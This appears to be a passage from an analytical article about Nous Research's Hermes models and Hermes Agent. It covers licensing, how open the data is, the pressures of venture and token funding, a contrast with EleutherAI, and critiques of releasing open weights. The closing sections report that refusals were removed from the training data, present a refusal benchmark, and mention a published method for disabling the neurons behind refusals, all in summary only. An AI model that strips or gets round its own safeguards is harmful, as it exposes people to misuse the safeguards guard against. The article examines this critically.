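| OpenHermes 2.5 dataset (by February 2024) | Not applicable | Published | Not established | Sources listed | Not established |
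| Hermes 3 (August 2024) | Published | Published in July 2025 | Modified version of a public training tool | Technical report | Meta's Llama licence |
| Forge API (November 2024) | Service only | None found | None found | Outlined in a blog post | None found |
| Hermes 4 (August 2025) | Published | Mostly unpublished, as far as is known | Training and evaluation code published | Technical report | Llama licence for the two larger models |
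| Hermes Agent (February 2026) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Published | Visible in the code | MIT |

Dina reported that Hermes Agent has an MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use. Anyone may change the software, sell it or build it into a closed product, as long as they keep the copyright notice.

TWiT's AI-generated summary of the interview with Quesnelle describes the Hermes models as fully open source, "including data and methods". That is fair for Hermes 3's data and methods after July 2025, but not for its licence. For Hermes 4, the description appears to be wrong about the data as well.

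### What Meta's licence allows

In its forum announcement of Hermes 4, Nous Research called it "our latest line of open-source models". Teknium and colleagues use the more accurate term "open-weight" in their report. Nous built the 70B and 405B versions on Llama 3.1, and a fine-tuned model still contains Meta's work, so Nous can't give users rights that Meta has kept. Featherless, a company that hosts the 70B model, accordingly lists its licence as "llama3" on the page *NousResearch/Hermes-4-70B*.

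Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* attaches conditions to free use. Anyone who distributes the model must include a notice of Meta's licence, and users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* applies the same terms to the small Hermes 3 model that Nous built on Llama 3.2.

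The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that exclude groups of users or kinds of use, and Meta's licence excludes both. OSAI Index's *DeepHermes*, an entry in an academic index of model openness, notes that the Initiative does not recognise Meta's licence as an open licence. LLM Reference's *Hermes 3 Models by Nous Research*, a catalogue page, uses the term more loosely, labelling the models "Open Source" while listing their commercial use as restricted.

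Most users will never notice these limits. The 700-million threshold depends on a company's size on a single date, so a startup that grows later doesn't have to ask Meta for permission. Meta has also dropped a condition that mattered to Nous. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows that Meta deleted a ban on using Llama or its output to improve other language models. Nous later filled part of the Hermes 4 dataset with solutions written by DeepHermes, which it had first built on Llama 3.1, and used the dataset to train a model based on Alibaba's Qwen3. The old rule would probably have forbidden this.

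Nous can also avoid Meta's terms by building on Qwen. *Hermes 4 14B* is based on Qwen3 14B, which Alibaba released under Apache 2.0, a licence the Open Source Initiative approves. But neither Meta nor Alibaba has published its pretraining data, so outsiders could not reproduce a Hermes model from scratch even if Nous released everything it had. This problem predates the seed round and comes from the cost of pretraining, and investors' money is one of the few ways to solve it.

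### Why the funding may fit the mission

Each extra download costs Nous almost nothing, and the new user may report a fault, write an extension or recommend the software at work. Nous Research said a competition for Hermes Agent plugins drew nearly 1,000 entries. Some users will pay for hosting or business features, the kind of revenue OSS Capital looks for in open-source companies. If Nous made the agent closed-source, it would lose its main way of finding customers.

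Funding also made the free releases more ambitious. Hermes 4 405B took 71,616 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, about 34 times as many as Hermes 3 405B took on the older H100s. Volunteers with gaming cards could not have trained it. The open releases may also have attracted help, since Teknium and colleagues thank three companies (Chutes, Modal and Morph Labs) for sponsoring some of the other computing.

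So far, Nous has kept Malhotra's promise that there would be no closed version of Hermes. When the company announced its $90 million round in October 2026, Rolnick published a note on its website, which Nous summarised as covering "what we have built, why it stays open, and where we go next". In it, according to Dina, Rolnick traced the company's origins to opposition to centralised, walled-off AI. The note is good evidence of what the chief executive wanted customers and investors to expect, but it doesn't bind a later chief executive, and no public term in the company's charter requires open releases.

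### Where investors' interests could diverge

A venture fund has to return money to its backers, usually within about ten years, so it needs Nous to be sold, list on a stock exchange or otherwise let investors cash out. For those who invested at a $1.5 billion valuation to triple their money, Nous would have to be worth $4.5 billion, assuming it issued no more shares. If a buyer would pay ten times annual revenue, Nous would need revenue of $450 million a year, equivalent to almost 1.9 million subscribers at $20 a month.

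Under the MIT licence, any cloud company can offer Hermes Agent at a lower price without paying Nous. The obvious defence is to keep some software closed. Nous Research's 2024 essay *Open Source AI Ethics*, which its blog lists as *From Black Box to Glass House*, says that closed source lets groups keep their competitive edge and is "often a necessity". Nous seems to have kept Forge closed. The business version of Hermes Agent could also be closed, but it is unclear how much of its code Nous will publish.

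Nous could also change the licence on future versions. Redis, a venture-backed database company, did this in March 2024, when it replaced a permissive licence with terms that restricted rival cloud services. Other developers continued the last open version under the name Valkey, and in 2025 Redis added an open-source licence again. Users of Hermes Agent could also continue its last open version, because Nous can't withdraw the MIT licence from copies it has already released, but they would have to maintain the software themselves.

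VentureBeat predicted in 2025 that a "tension between idealism and practicality" would probably define the company's move into commercial services. A later project suggests that this tension may affect the models' answers as well as who can use them. Quesnelle had said that the user, not the company, should decide a model's values. Nous Research has since retrained a Qwen model to "reinforce Western values" and measured the change with 803 prompts, though anyone who can download the weights can train the model back. American businesses might prefer the retrained model to the Chinese original, but Nous may have had no customer in mind.

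None of the reporting on Nous links an investor to a decision about what to release. The closest it comes is a statement to Schwartz in which Arjun Balaji, a partner at Paradigm, praised the "open, community-oriented approach" as a contrast to the closed laboratories. The release dates don't show a turn towards secrecy either. Nous released Atropos, its framework for training environments, four days after the news of Paradigm's investment, and the Hermes 3 dataset in July. It then seems to have withheld most of the Hermes 4 data. Nous had a commercial reason to do so, because rivals could have trained on the data, but legal doubts or lack of time would explain the decision equally well.

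### The planned token

Nous's plan to reward people who lend GPUs could create a different kind of pressure from venture funding if the rewards are tokens. Shareholders need the company to make money eventually, but token holders can profit from rising demand for the token long before there is a useful product. A company that holds many of the tokens may be tempted to overpromise, or to require the token where an ordinary payment would do.

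Open weights make it harder to create lasting demand for a token, because once the network trains and publishes a model, people can use it without owning any tokens. Nous could support the token's price by giving holders early or exclusive access to models, but that would contradict its mission, and there is no record of such a plan.

Malhotra acknowledged to Schwartz that AI researchers distrust crypto, largely because there is "a lot of room for grift". He said Nous was a serious research lab and needed crypto both for payments and to discourage participants from sending back bad data to corrupt a model. He called crypto "really the only way" to make such a large and democratic training run possible.

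That last claim is too strong. Willison compared the idea to SETI@home, a project in which unpaid volunteers lent their home computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page also lists Hermes 4.3, a model the company post-trained entirely on its distributed network, apparently before issuing a token. But post-training takes far less computing than pretraining, and people may not lend expensive GPUs for months without payment. In April 2025 Nous was still considering paying them in Solana's existing currency instead. This would remove much of the conflict, since Nous would not control the supply or profit from selling new tokens.

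### EleutherAI's non-profit route

EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-J, faced a similar choice. It also began on Discord, in 2020, when volunteers set out to make an open equivalent of GPT-3. In early 2023 it formed a non-profit research institute with donations from companies including Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva.

The donors received no shares, so EleutherAI did not have to produce something it could sell. That year it released Pythia, a set of models for studying how language models change as they learn. Researchers could download the weights, the training data in the order the models saw it, and 154 saved stages of each model's training. Pythia is much closer to fully open than anything in the Hermes series, because EleutherAI did the pretraining itself.

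EleutherAI gave up scale by staying a non-profit. Its largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, and it can't offer investors a share of future profits to pay for a bigger one. It also depends on donors, who may stop giving when their own businesses struggle. Nous gave up part of its ownership and some of its freedom to ignore the market, but in return it raised about $160 million and could pay for a widely used agent as well as research.

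Part of the difference comes from the two groups' goals. EleutherAI needed complete records for its research, while Nous mainly wanted to give people capable models they could control. Non-profit status also doesn't guarantee openness. OpenAI had a non-profit parent when it withheld GPT-3's weights.

### Models that cannot be recalled

Some critics would object that Nous has followed its mission too closely. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't block dangerous requests, ban users or withdraw the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Releasing a safer version later doesn't remove the old copies.

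The objection applies especially to Hermes because Nous trains it to refuse less. Teknium and colleagues removed refusals from the Hermes 3 training data. To test Hermes 4, the team wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that commercial models usually refuse, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories where refusing earns points: certain harms to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, compared with 21.7 for Llama 3.1 405B and 11.34 for OpenAI's GPT-5. VentureBeat noted that Nous's models have some guardrails.

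Teknium and colleagues argue that guardrails belong in the systems people build around a model, because a model by itself has very little power to act. This works for a business that wants to protect its customers, but not against someone who downloads the weights to cause harm, since that person also decides which guardrails to install.

In the 2024 essay, Nous Research replies that closed models aren't secure either, citing a breach of OpenAI's internal messages and the leak of Miqu, a Mistral model. Only the Miqu leak is a close comparison, because the model itself got out. Leaks show that secrecy can fail, but a developer that publishes all its models guarantees that outsiders can get them.

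Nous also argues that outside researchers need a model's weights to test whether it is safe, and that openness stops a few companies or politicians from controlling the technology. It cites Linux, saying its developers fix security flaws more than 50% faster than closed-source companies. The research argument is strong, since access through an online service doesn't let outsiders examine a model's internal workings. The Linux comparison is weaker, because Linux users install fixes to stay safe, while someone misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

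The essay also argues that books and search engines already contain dangerous information, and that a language model no more makes someone a bioterrorist than a cookbook makes them a great chef. The comparison works only if a model does nothing more than supply information. Chefs learn through practice and correction, and a model can provide some of that by answering questions and finding mistakes. Hermes Agent can also carry out tasks on a computer. The stronger defence is that Hermes adds little to the danger, because Meta had already released Llama and others could remove its refusals. Nous Research has since published a method for finding and disabling the neurons involved in refusal. The method supports the claim that refusals offer weak protection in any open-weight model, but it also makes refusals easier to remove.
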